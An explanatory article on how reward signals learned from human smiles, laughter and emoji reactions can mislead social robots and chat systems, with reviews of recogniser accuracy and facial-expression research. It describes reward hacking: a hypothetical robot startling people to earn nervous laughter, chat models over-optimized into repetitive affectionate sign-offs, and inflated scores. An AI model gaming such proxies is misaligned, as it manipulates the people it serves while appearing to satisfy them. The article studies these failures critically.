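# How reward functions learned from human reactions go wrong

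## What it means to learn a reward from human reactions

Robots and chat systems can learn from the way people react to them. Software turns a smile, a laugh, a tone of voice or a tapped heart emoji into a score, and a training procedure adjusts the system's behaviour to raise the score. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. Much of the early work concerns social robots, machines with bodies that talk, play or work with people. All of it assumes that a person who reacts warmly is satisfied.

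Suppose a companion robot scores points whenever the person in front of it smiles or laughs. Its designers hope it will learn to be good company. But sudden noises make people jump and then laugh, and nervous laughter scores as well as any other kind, so the robot learns to make more sudden noises. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, described a hypothetical case like this, warning of robots that would keep surprising people or drawing nervous laughter from them to earn reward. A milder problem has occurred in practice. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chat models partly on predicted heart emojis and found that optimizing too strongly for that signal produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

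### States, actions and rewards

In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, for example, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) trained a joke-telling Reeti robot, which has a movable face, using only its listener's smiles and laughs as feedback.

The *state* is the situation as the system represents it. For this robot, the state was two numbers, the estimated probabilities that the listener was smiling and that the listener was laughing. An *action* is something the system can do. This robot could tell one of three kinds of joke, pull a grimace, play a sound, or combine these. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions in each state. Weber and colleagues had the robot try every category of action once. After that, it usually chose the category with the best estimated results so far, but one time in ten it chose at random in case it had missed a better one.

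The *reward* is the number the system receives for each action, and the *reward function* is the rule that produces it. Weber and colleagues averaged the smile readings from the punchline to the end of the act, did the same for detected laughter, and gave each half the weight:

R = ½ × (average smile reading) + ½ × (average laughter reading)

In an invented example, a joke that draws a smile reading of 0.7 and a laughter reading of 0.3 gets an estimated reward of 0.5, while a loud bang that draws readings of 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.7. The formula has no term for whether the listener enjoyed the bang, so the bang gets the higher estimate. The policy then starts to favour it, although no one programmed it to startle people.

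Training usually aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later ones usually counted for less. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, give the standard form:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step into the future. With γ at 0.9, a smile ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same smile now. With γ at 0.5, it counts for about 0.1% as much. γ therefore determines how readily the system gives up a laugh now for a better mood later.

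### Written rewards and learned rewards

Designers can write a reward function by hand or have software learn one, called a *reward model*, from data. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used both in one experiment, described in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Their hand-written reward function gave a simulated taxi 6 points for picking up a passenger and took away 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Seventeen people then watched the taxi drive, knowing that their pay depended on its earnings, while a camera recorded them. A neural network learned to estimate, from their facial and head movements alone, which of the three rewards the taxi had just received.

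The network is a reward model, and it can score behaviour to which nobody has assigned points. Cui and colleagues tested it live with ten new observers, and in nine of the ten sessions the taxi did better than one driving at random. Random driving is a weak baseline, though, and the facial reactions were hard to interpret. When six people from the research team watched the recordings and tried to rank the three events, only one did reliably better than chance.

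For chat systems, the data are usually comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat system is then trained to score well with the reward model.

Many reaction-based systems mix the two approaches. The joke robot's formula was hand-written, but its inputs came from a laughter detector trained on recordings. Kingsford's "Social Reward Function" is built the same way, as a weighted sum of the emotions that software detects in faces and voices. A mixed system can go wrong in both ways. The detector may classify a cough as a laugh, and the formula may give a genuine laugh too much weight.

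### Explicit and implicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that a person gives on purpose to teach or rate the system. In one experiment in Akalin and Loutfi's survey, people trained a robot dog by stroking it when it did well and tapping it when it did badly. *Implicit feedback* is a reaction that a person shows without meaning to teach the system anything. In another experiment in the survey, a robot adjusted its distance, gaze and speed to reduce signs of discomfort, which it measured by how much people shifted their bodies and how long they looked at it. Akalin and Loutfi describe explicit feedback as direct and free of noise. Implicit feedback is noisy, and its quality depends on the *recogniser*, the software that turns video, sound or text into an estimate of the reaction.

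A smile can be deliberate feedback or a spontaneous reaction, depending on the person's intention. In several robot experiments before Cui and colleagues' study, researchers asked people to teach with their facial expressions, so a smile was a deliberate signal. Cui and colleagues told their participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

The heart emoji is harder to classify. Han and colleagues call it an implicit signal, although users leave one deliberately, by pressing and holding a message. Even so, a heart isn't necessarily a rating. Han and colleagues found that people often use it to end a conversation warmly. A reward model that treats every heart as a rating will therefore learn from some hearts that were meant as goodbyes, along with those that were meant to rate an answer.

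### Why designers want reactions

Users rarely give explicit feedback. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant receive a heart. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an earlier estimate that only 1–3% of users ever leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that asking users for more feedback can disrupt the conversation. Akalin and Loutfi note that even people who agree to act as trainers get bored or tired and respond less as the sessions go on.

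People react without being asked, and reacting takes no effort. Their reactions can also supply a reward at nearly every step, called a *dense* reward, whereas a task such as fetching a cup supplies one only at the end. These reactions can be brain signals as well as facial expressions. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used decoded brain signals as a dense reward for a simulated robot arm, which then performed about as well as an arm trained on a dense reward that engineers had designed.

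Social robots have a further reason to learn from live reactions. A walking robot can practise for thousands of hours in simulation, because engineers can model floors and joints. Kingsford wrote in 2022 that the people a social robot meets cannot be simulated. Akalin and Loutfi make the weaker claim that simulating a person would require a predictive model of human behaviour and social norms, which is very difficult to build. Real encounters are slow, tire users and wear out hardware, so designers have reason to make the robot learn as much as possible from each one.

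Human reactions do carry some information about what people prefer. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid participants as they read answers from chat systems. A model that saw only the text picked the answer a participant preferred 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Adding mouse and gaze data raised that to 64%. Liu and colleagues had less success with the follow-up messages in ordinary chat logs, which improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

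When a user doesn't react to an answer, it is hard to tell whether they liked it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is happy with an answer but has no reason to copy it. Some kinds of answer also invite more reactions than others, regardless of quality.

Companies have made larger claims for the approach. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application*, an undated product page, advertises a voice interface that learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". In CDO Magazine, the company's chief executive, Alan Cowen, contrasts "superficial human ratings" with AI that learns from "proxies of human happiness". Reactions are harder to give carelessly than star ratings, but they are still proxies, as Cowen calls them, and they reflect how well the system has served someone only if several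 conditions hold.

### From a feeling to a policy

Five links connect the person's experience to the system's behaviour, and a different error can enter at each.

1. **What the person feels.** A pleasant moment may come from something that serves the person badly, and an unpleasant one from something useful, such as hard exercise.
2. **What the person shows.** The expression may not match the feeling; Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.
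3. **What the recogniser reads.** The software may mistake one expression for another, or miss it.
4. **How the system adds up the readings.** The total may credit a reaction to the wrong action, or favour many small laughs over one lasting benefit.
5. **What the policy does to the person.** The system may learn to produce the reaction by means that leave the person no better off.

The fifth link leads back to the first, because the policy's actions change what the person feels next. This loop makes some errors far more serious than others. In Weber and colleagues' study, a few listeners needed time to get a joke and laughed only after the next act had begun, so the joke received no reward. The researchers judged such cases to be rare noise that later learning would overwrite, which is reasonable if the delays affect all kinds of joke equally. But an error that always favours the same action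 will not average out, because each round of training makes that action, and therefore the error, more common.

In the startling robot example, the recogniser correctly detects that the person is laughing. The error begins at the second link, because the laughter comes from nerves instead of amusement, and the policy then amplifies that error. A better laughter detector would not help unless it could tell nervous laughter from amused laughter.

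### Proxies, reward hacking and artificial inflation

The *intended objective* is what the designers want the system to achieve, which here is a person who is actually satisfied or well served. No sensor measures that, so designers substitute a *proxy*, a quantity they can measure. Han and colleagues write that they rely on hearts as a practical stand-in and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

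A *specification failure* occurs when a reward function gives high reward to behaviour its designers did not want. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy raises its reward while doing worse on the intended objective. Reward hacking shows up in behaviour, whereas a specification failure is a flaw in the reward function and can go unnoticed. A robot that receives full reward for nervous laughter has a specification failure from the day it is switched on. It hacks its reward only once its policy has shifted towards startling people and they are worse off for being around it. Neither term implies that the robot has any concept of cheating.

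Authors use "reward hacking" differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to exploiting any loophole instead of doing the intended task, such as when a robot triggers a sensor without finishing its job. Under the narrower definition, that robot counts only if it now does the job worse than before. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what a model learns during training, and "specification gaming" for exploiting a badly specified task once the model is in use. Wang and colleagues treat the two terms as near-synonyms.

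*Artificial inflation* is a rise in reaction-based reward with no matching rise in the person's satisfaction. It overlaps with reward hacking, and the startling robot is an example of both. But if a robot gets polite smiles by greeting the same person every two minutes, and the person ends up no happier or unhappier, the robot has inflated its reward without hacking it in the strict sense.

Scores can be inflated without a system that learns. Kingsford wanted the Social Reward Function to serve both as a training signal and as a common measure for robots from different laboratories, but saw that researchers might raise a robot's score, knowingly or not, through their choice of scenario, setting and participants. The robot may then be behaving exactly as before, and only a better experiment will expose the error. Inflation found by a learning system is instead fixed by changing the reward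 function or the training.

The joke robot shows how easily the design of an experiment can change the score. Weber and colleagues had 24 students each do one session with the learning robot and one with a version that chose its acts at random. Half the students met the learning robot first. The learning robot earned clearly more reward in the first session, but the random robot did better in the second. Weber and colleagues attributed this to first impressions, saying that students who had enjoyed the first robot kept laughing at the second.

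Another explanation is that the twelve students who laughed more in both sessions may simply laugh more easily than the other half of the sample. The two groups had rated their own sense of humour about equally, but that is weak evidence of how readily someone laughs at a robot. Under either explanation, a laboratory that measured only the second sessions would have scored the random robot above the one that learned.

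## How faces and voices are turned into a reward signal

Every score in the joke robot's experiment came from software that estimated how likely a student was to be smiling or laughing. The designer of such a system must decide how it detects reactions and how many points each reaction earns. Kingsford left the designer to set the points by hand. Cui and colleagues trained a neural network to learn the point values from recordings of people who had money at stake.

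### The Social Reward Function

Kingsford based the design on how children learn. Infants acquire social skills from so little experience that Kingsford argued evolution must give them desires and perceptual abilities that work like a reward function. Engineers could build those abilities into a robot's reward and let it learn the rest from people.

Kingsford considered two other routes. Engineers could script every interaction, which would limit the robot to what they already understand. Or the robot could pick up social skills as a by-product of working on tasks with people. It would then have to learn what evolution built into children as well as what children learn for themselves, which Kingsford thought would take far too much data.

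The built-in part also had to be small, because every extra rule assumes more about what good social behaviour looks like, and a rule that holds in one culture may fail in another. Kingsford looked for abilities that infants show very early or that people share across cultures, and chose four: simple facial expressions, emotion in the voice, touch, and interaction itself. The first version leaves out touch, because some robots and situations invite more touching than others, which could inflate their scores.

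Infants may well recognise a happy face from birth, but that doesn't mean a robot should produce as many happy faces as it can. Kingsford's best reply is that people have built stable, cooperative societies although they can observe only one another's outward behaviour. But people also use context. They know that an actor in tears may not be sad and that a comedian shouting on stage may not be angry. The Social Reward Function cannot handle either of Kingsford's examples, because it treats every scene as one person showing some mixture of seven emotions.

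### From a face to a number

At each moment, a face model examines the video and gives a number to each of seven categories: happiness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and neutral. Three voice models do the same for the sound. The software scales each model's list of numbers so that their squares add up to 1, then averages the three voice lists. That leaves one list for the face, x_FER, and one for the voice, x_SER (the abbreviations stand for facial and speech emotion recognition). The reward is

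r = k_FER w_FER·x_FER + k_SER w_SER·x_SER

Each w is a list of weights, one per emotion. The dot means multiplying each reading by its weight and adding up the results. The squares of the weights in each list add up to 1, so the two k values alone set how much the face counts relative to the voice. Kingsford treats all these numbers as choices for the designer.

To see how the formula behaves, take an invented case in which the designer gives happiness a weight of +1, surprise and neutral 0, and each of the four negative emotions −1. The squares of these weights add up to 5, so scaling divides each of them by √5, or about 2.24. Let k_FER be 1 and leave the voice out. The robot hands someone the glasses they were looking for. The person barely reacts, and the face model returns 0.98 for neutral and 0.20 for happiness:

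r = 0.20 / √5 ≈ 0.09

Later the robot drops a tray behind the same person, who jumps and then bursts out laughing. The model returns 0.80 for happiness and 0.60 for surprise:

r = 0.80 / √5 ≈ 0.36

The tray earns four times as much as the glasses, although the model classified both faces correctly. If it had classified the jump as fear instead of surprise, the tray would have earned (0.80 − 0.60) / √5, or about 0.09, the same as the glasses. So the reward for startling someone depends on whether the model can distinguish surprise from fear, which is hard. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) tested a leading face model on photographs that were new to it. Surprise and fear were among the pairs of emotions it confused most.

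Kingsford's results include a third component, a "presence" reward. The conclusion also lists it as part of the function, but it is missing from the formula. Across Kingsford's test clips, the face component averaged −0.009 and the voice component −0.070, yet the combined reward averaged +0.027. Two negative averages can't produce a positive one when their weights are positive, which suggests that the combined reward did include the presence term. This term presumably rewards the robot when it detects a person in front of it. If so, a robot would get some reward just for keeping people nearby.

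### Checking the score against human judgement

To test the function, Kingsford searched YouTube for "crying", "debate", "interview", "scene" and "senate hearing", kept 75 videos of people interacting naturally, and cut them into 437 ten-second clips. Each clip had a human-assigned label from −2 to +2 for how much reward a robot would deserve for causing the scene.

The correlation between the function's score and the label was 0.491, which Kingsford called moderate, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The face component alone reached 0.486 and the voice component alone 0.142. Kingsford concluded that including the voice improves the match, but the gain over the face alone is only 0.005, and some of it may come from the presence term. The clips are also not fully independent, since almost six came from each video on average.

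| Human label | Clips | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative | 29 | −0.258 |
| Slightly negative | 26 | −0.033 |
| Neutral | 158 | −0.087 |
| Slightly positive | 205 | 0.145 |
| Strongly positive | 19 | 0.215 |

The order breaks down in the middle, where neutral clips, more than a third of the sample, scored lower on average than slightly negative ones. Kingsford re-examined six neutral clips with low scores. In three, the speaker was highly *aroused*, which in psychology means worked up in any way, pleasant or unpleasant. One speaker was a comedian with an aggressive delivery on his own podcast, and another was Robert Gates, the former US defence secretary, speaking neutrally. The software tends to classify such intensity as anger or fear because none of its seven categories stands for arousal. A robot trained on this reward would learn to steer people away from lively conversation.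 In two of the other three clips, Kingsford decided that the human label was wrong.

The top of the scale is unreliable too. The highest-scoring clip, at 0.907, was labelled only slightly positive, and no strongly positive clip scored above 0.596. Some of that difference is chance, because there were 205 slightly positive clips and only 19 strongly positive ones. But a learning system moves towards whatever scores highest, so errors at the top of the scale affect it more than errors elsewhere.

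None of this involved a robot. Kingsford had proposed a second kind of test, in which people would meet robots without knowing that anyone was studying their reactions, but COVID restrictions prevented it. Kingsford then checked ten published datasets, but none could replace the test because eight contained no robots, one had no sound, and the participants in the last knew about the experiment.

In the YouTube results, when people are talking to other people, the score can usually distinguish a clearly bad scene from a good one. It is poor at judging the ordinary scenes in between, where a household robot would spend most of its time. These results are too limited to support Kingsford's inference that the function gives a valid reward for social robotics.

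### Recognisers away from their training data

Kingsford also retrained each component model from scratch and tested it separately on people who were not in its training data. The face model classified 69% of images correctly. Two of the voice models were right about a third of the time. For the remaining voice model, MevonAI, Kingsford's summary table gives 34%, but the detailed results give 16%. If that model was choosing among all eight emotions in its training recordings, random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

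The voice models' developers had published accuracies of 57% to 80%, though on data they chose themselves. Much of the problem seems to be that the models handle new speakers poorly. One voice model correctly classified 97% of its training recordings but only 33% of recordings by speakers who were not in its training data. It had apparently learned how particular actors sounded when angry or sad, and this did not carry over well to other people.

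Some mistakes have no effect on the reward. The face model labelled disgust as anger in 20% of cases, but the invented weights above give both the same penalty. The voice models made more damaging errors. One labelled happy speech as fear 22% of the time and as anger another 22%, so a robot relying on it would lose points for almost half the happy remarks it heard. Another labelled calm speech as disgust 23% of the time.

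The training data partly explain this. The face model learned from FER2013, which *OpenAHBU* (2026) describes as a collection of 35,887 greyscale pictures, each 48 pixels square, that researchers gathered by searching the web for emotion-related words. The voice models learned from much narrower material. In one collection, 24 actors with neutral North American accents speak and sing scripted sentences in eight emotions. In another, two women say 200 different words, each at the end of the phrase "say the word". Few people talk to a robot at home this way. Kingsford expected the voice data to be the weak point and thought faces from the web would probably cover the expressions people show to robots.

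Later evidence on faces is less reassuring. Jamróz and colleagues trained three leading face models on each of three large collections of web photographs, then tested every version on all three. Each model did best on a collection when it had been trained on that collection. POSTER++, trained on the collection RAF-DB, classified 92% of RAF-DB's test images correctly but only 49% of those in AffectNet. Another model, DAN, fell from 76% to 37%. These drops occurred between sets of web photographs, so accuracy could fall further with a robot's camera in a dim living room. One cause of the drops is that each collection's annotators had different ideas of what an expression such as fear looks like.

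The errors are also systematic. Happy faces are the most common in all three collections and the easiest to classify, while fear and disgust are among the hardest. A version of POSTER++ trained on a collection with many neutral faces labelled too many others as neutral. If it labelled a frightened face as neutral, the robot would receive no penalty for frightening someone, instead of a penalty of about 0.45 under the invented weights. Kingsford's function made the opposite error and marked neutral scenes as negative. Engineers who pick a training set for convenience therefore also unknowingly choose the direction in which their reward is biased.

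The only way to find out is to test the recogniser on labelled recordings of people with social robots. Kingsford called this a catch-22 because hardly any such recordings existed, and hoped that early use of the function would produce them.

Software that reads faces will also seem more accurate when tested on people who know it is watching than it is with people who have forgotten the camera. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train a program to play a Mario game by pressing keys for good and bad moves. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would count too. Those visitors exaggerated their expressions, and it became easier to predict from their faces which key they had pressed. In fact only the keys counted, and the program learned from faces alone only in a later simulation.

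### Learning what a reaction is worth

EMPATHIC, the system that Cui and colleagues built, links facial movements directly to how well things are going for the person, without first naming an emotion. To learn that link, the researchers needed people who cared about an outcome whose value was known, and the simulated taxi met both requirements.

Each participant began with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 to lease a taxi for each of three sessions. They gained or lost chips according to the taxi's earnings, and at the end they exchanged what was left for a gift card. Participants also chose among taxis that differed only in appearance, because the researchers thought that choosing would make them care more. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so participants had plenty to react to.

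A program called OpenFace tracked each person's facial muscle and head movements 30 times a second. The network took a short stretch of these measurements, starting when the taxi hit something, because people often react late. It returned the probabilities that the event was worth +6, −1 or −5.

One reaction is weak evidence, so the system combined many. The three rewards can be assigned to the three kinds of object in six ways, and the system started with all six equally likely. Suppose the taxi hits a roadblock and, from the observer's face, the network gives a 60% probability to −1. The system multiplies the probability of each assignment in which roadblocks are worth −1 by 0.6, and multiplies the others by the lower probabilities the network gave to +6 and −5. It then rescales the six results to add up to 1. Over a session, one assignment can become more likely than the rest even if most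 single reactions are ambiguous.

When the six researchers tried to rank the events themselves, they saw the objects only as coloured blocks. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for guessing and −1 for a reversed one. The six averaged 0.21, with a best score of 0.57 and a worst of −0.18.

The network did better than chance on sessions it had not trained on, though these featured the same 17 people. The live test involved new people, and nine of its ten sessions beat random driving. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran the test in their own homes without paying anyone, which removed the main reason for observers to care how the taxi did. Even so, in seven sessions the assignment the system rated most likely at the end was one that leads to the best driving.

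In the last test, fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. The network had learned only from reactions to the taxi task. Cui and colleagues averaged the network's positivity ratings of the reactions to each of eight arm movements, and the resulting ranking correlated with the true one (τ = 0.70). This is the best evidence that the link between faces and outcomes carries over from one task to another. But it rests on eight movements and on reactions averaged across the whole group, and a robot in someone's home would not have a group's reactions to average.

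EMPATHIC's greater weakness is that its labels depend on the researchers knowing the value of every event, which they had set themselves in dollars. Nobody knows the correct value of a good conversation or a comforting remark, so a companion robot would have no equivalent labels to train on. The participants also had nothing to do but watch, whereas a person at home may be smiling at a phone instead of reacting to the robot.

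### Robots with fixed smile and laugh detectors

Most robots that learn from faces use a simpler rule and treat smiles as positive feedback. In Cui and colleagues' recordings, however, smiling was only weakly related to whether the taxi had just done something good or bad, even though smiles were a large share of the annotated reactions. Frowns and nods were more informative.

Akalin and Loutfi describe several robots with fixed rules of this kind. One summarised scientific documents and received −1, 0 or 1 point for each sentence, depending on whether software classified the reader's face as showing dislike, neutrality or liking. For Tega, a robot tutor for young children, the reward was a weighted sum of engagement and *valence* (how pleasant an emotion is). The commercial program Affectiva estimated both from the child's face. In another study with Tega, the reward combined engagement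 with points for the child's progress in language, so part of it depended on what the tutor was meant to improve.

Weber and colleagues put the reliability of their joke robot's smile and laugh detection at about 80%. Their laughter detector had correctly classified 84% of short sound segments in recordings of people telling stories. The 79% they quote for smiles comes from an earlier model that used a depth camera. They replaced that setup with commercial software and a webcam before the experiment.

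They also used each detector's confidence as a measure of how strongly the person was laughing or smiling. Confidence and intensity often rise together, but a modest smile in good light can produce a higher reward than a broad one in shadow. To give laughter more weight, they ignored the laughter detector's readings until it registered a laugh. A short burst at the end of an act could therefore count for as much as laughter throughout.

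The reward didn't closely match the students' opinions. The learning robot earned more reward in the first session, but the students rated the random robot as funnier on some questionnaire items. Weber and colleagues thought this was because the random robot varied its act more. When asked which robot they preferred, 54% of the students chose the one they had met second and 25% chose the one they had met first.

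### How accurate recognisers are now

Software for recognising emotion has improved since 2022, much more for faces than for voices. The best recent test on natural speech is a 2025 competition that used podcast recordings instead of acted speech. *MEDUSA* (2025) describes the winning system, which combined 14 models and classified 43% of clips correctly across eight emotions. That is more accurate than the voice models Kingsford used, and on harder material, but it would still give a robot the wrong emotion more than half the time.

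A system can have higher accuracy and still do poorly on less common emotions. One system in *Lessons Learnt* (2025) classified 60.5% of clips correctly on another of the competition's test sets, but scored only 0.355 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common emotions equally. The entry described in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) beat more than 95% of submissions with a macro F1 just above 0.4.

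For faces, the biggest change is the arrival of vision-language models, which take in images as well as text and need no special training on emotions. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven of them on computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the five emotions that experts agree about most, such as anger and amusement, agreement between two experts was 0.468. Agreement between a model and an individual expert averaged 0.553, and all eleven models scored above 0.468.

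That result depends on how the model is prompted. Hallmen and colleagues asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion and used the probability it gave to "yes". The portraits' creators had instead asked models to list exactly 25 emotions for every face, which forced them to make up most of the list. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no better than chance with that prompt and 0.432 with a different one. A reward built from such a model could therefore be a useful signal or pure noise, depending on the prompt.

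The experts who set the human standard also agreed little with one another, at only 0.202 across all 40 emotions in the test. For one portrait, one expert gave relief the highest possible rating, while two others saw none.

Still portraits with clear expressions are an easy case. The competition described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what a robot needs. Its first task was to tell from webcam video of someone's face whether they were watching a robot or a person fail at something, or a scene in which nothing went wrong. The organisers' network had a balanced accuracy of 0.504, where guessing gives 0.5. It labelled nearly every clip a failure, and 87% of the clips were failures. For the second task, people watched the start of a scene and predicted whether it would end well, and models had to infer those predictions from their faces. The organisers'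 network did only slightly better than chance. Three teams entered models that beat at least one of these baselines, but the paper gives no scores for them.

In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) showed Gemini models 36 videos of people exchanging objects with a robot while building a bird feeder, and compared the models' descriptions of each person's emotions with those of human observers. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.860, and an older face classifier paired with an object detector scored 0.771. The older system often labelled people's emotions as negative when observers saw them as concentrating or content.

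The newer model's advantage came mostly from describing the whole scene. When Hong and colleagues made it choose a single emotion from a list of seven, it was not significantly better than the old classifier. A reward function like Kingsford's, which needs a number for each of seven emotions, would therefore lose much of that advantage. The newer model was also slow, taking 6.82 seconds per reading. By then a robot in conversation has usually moved on to something else, so the reward could easily go to the wrong action.

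Hong and colleagues then had 40 people pack bags of sweets with a robot that sometimes made a deliberate mistake, and asked them after each delivery to describe how they felt. The similarity between Gemini's descriptions and people's own was 0.693, well below the 0.860 for observers. The difference in tasks could explain the gap, as could people's memories shifting before they wrote their answers. But Hong and colleagues think it is more likely that the model described how people looked because it had only the evidence an onlooker would have.

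## What smiles, laughter and frowns reveal about satisfaction

Better software would remove many of the errors described so far, but even a perfect recogniser could detect only that a person was smiling, and people smile for many reasons. Psychologists have long disagreed about how closely expressions match feelings.

### Two views of facial expression

According to the *basic-emotion* view, which the psychologist Paul Ekman did most to establish, each of a few emotions has a typical expression, such as a smile for happiness or a scowl for anger. People depart from these expressions when something interferes, such as a rule of politeness or an effort to hide what they feel, so on this view a smile is a noisy measure of happiness. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) note in their review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that few scientists on either side of the debate expect emotions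 and expressions to match perfectly.

Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli instead treat expressions as signals that people use to influence one another. In their view, a person's expression depends on who is present and what the person wants from them. Someone angry at an obstacle may scowl in one situation and smile in another, because smiling is sometimes a better way to get past it.

Crivelli and colleagues tested this on judo fighters who had just won a match. They looked for the *Duchenne smile*, which lifts the lips, raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Many researchers have taken it as a sign of real happiness. In one study, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, and all 8 were interacting with someone when they did. In another, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

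If a smile is a noisy reading of happiness, a robot can average many smiles and most of the noise will cancel out. But a smile may instead be a signal to an audience, which is often the robot itself. People may smile to encourage it or to be polite while they wait for it to finish, and averaging won't remove a bias that is present every time.

The dispute also affects the Social Reward Function, which Kingsford built on abilities that infants seem to have from the start and that cultures share. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the research does not support the claim that infants and young children recognise specific emotions in faces. The evidence across cultures is also mixed. For example, Ekman's scheme assigns a wide-eyed, gasping face to fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a threat. A reward function with seven fixed emotions may therefore assume more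 about culture than Kingsford intended.

### How closely faces follow feelings

The figures that Barrett and colleagues cite come mainly from a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. During an emotional episode, people made the predicted face 22% of the time on average, and from 11% to 35% of the time depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measured emotion averaged 0.31. Barrett and colleagues concluded that these faces carry some information but are too unreliable to justify inferring what someone feels.

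*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is an update of an earlier analysis. The average co-occurrence between an emotion and its predicted expression was 0.13 when the researchers counted only complete expressions, and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

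A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is about 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. It also objects that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that compared the same person at different times.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. A correlation of 0.30 is large for social psychology, but it means differences in expression account for only about 9% of the differences in feeling. That is clear evidence that faces and feelings are linked, but it makes the face a poor instrument for measuring feeling. The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* similarly argues that both camps can claim victory when the correlation is between zero and one.

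The reply's objection about missing studies matters more for robots than for the general dispute, because a household robot watches the same few people over time and often sees amused reactions. If the link between expression and feeling is stronger in such cases, the published averages understate what the robot could learn. There is also evidence that faces convey more than the six classic expressions capture. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish what people felt.

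Researchers can't observe a feeling directly, so they usually compare expressions with what participants say they feel. People describe their feelings imperfectly, which can make a real link between expression and feeling look weaker than it is. Bodily measurements don't solve the problem, because they also vary within a single emotion. In anger, for instance, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same.

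A reward designer also needs to know how often people make the expression when they do *not* have the feeling. Most of these studies do not report this, and Barrett and colleagues list it as unknown for adults' spontaneous expressions. Suppose someone is pleased with a robot half the time and smiles in 35% of those moments. If they also smile in 15% of the other moments, a smile means a 70% chance that they are pleased. If they smile in 30% of the other moments, the chance falls to 54%, barely above the 50% chance without seeing the smile.

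### Smiling through frustration

In one experiment, people smiled in situations designed to annoy them. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, asked 27 graduate students to evaluate a web form. A large timer counted the seconds beside a false message that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The form rejected the date, then rejected an answer as too short, and then required the students to solve nearly illegible puzzles and rejected every answer. Finally, it prompted them to look at the camera and explain why they had been slower than almost everyone else.

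The researchers dropped the data from three students who saw through the set-up. Close to 90% of the rest smiled while frustrated, although they reported strong frustration afterwards. In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating memory and tried to show frustration in their faces, and close to 90% of them did not smile. People who act out frustration apparently follow a stereotype that frustrated people do not, so a recogniser trained on actors would wrongly learn that frustrated people rarely smile.

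The students were alone in the room, so politeness doesn't fully explain their smiles. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students may have been smiling to cope, or communicating with an imagined listener. They cite an experiment by Fridlund in which people who believed friends were watching the same pleasant video in another room smiled as much as people who watched with friends beside them. A chat system with a camera could therefore pick up social smiles from a user who is alone.

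Requiring a Duchenne smile would not solve the problem. People can produce one deliberately, and often do to show friendliness or submission. Hoque and colleagues also cite a study in which preschool children gave more Duchenne smiles after failing a task than after succeeding.

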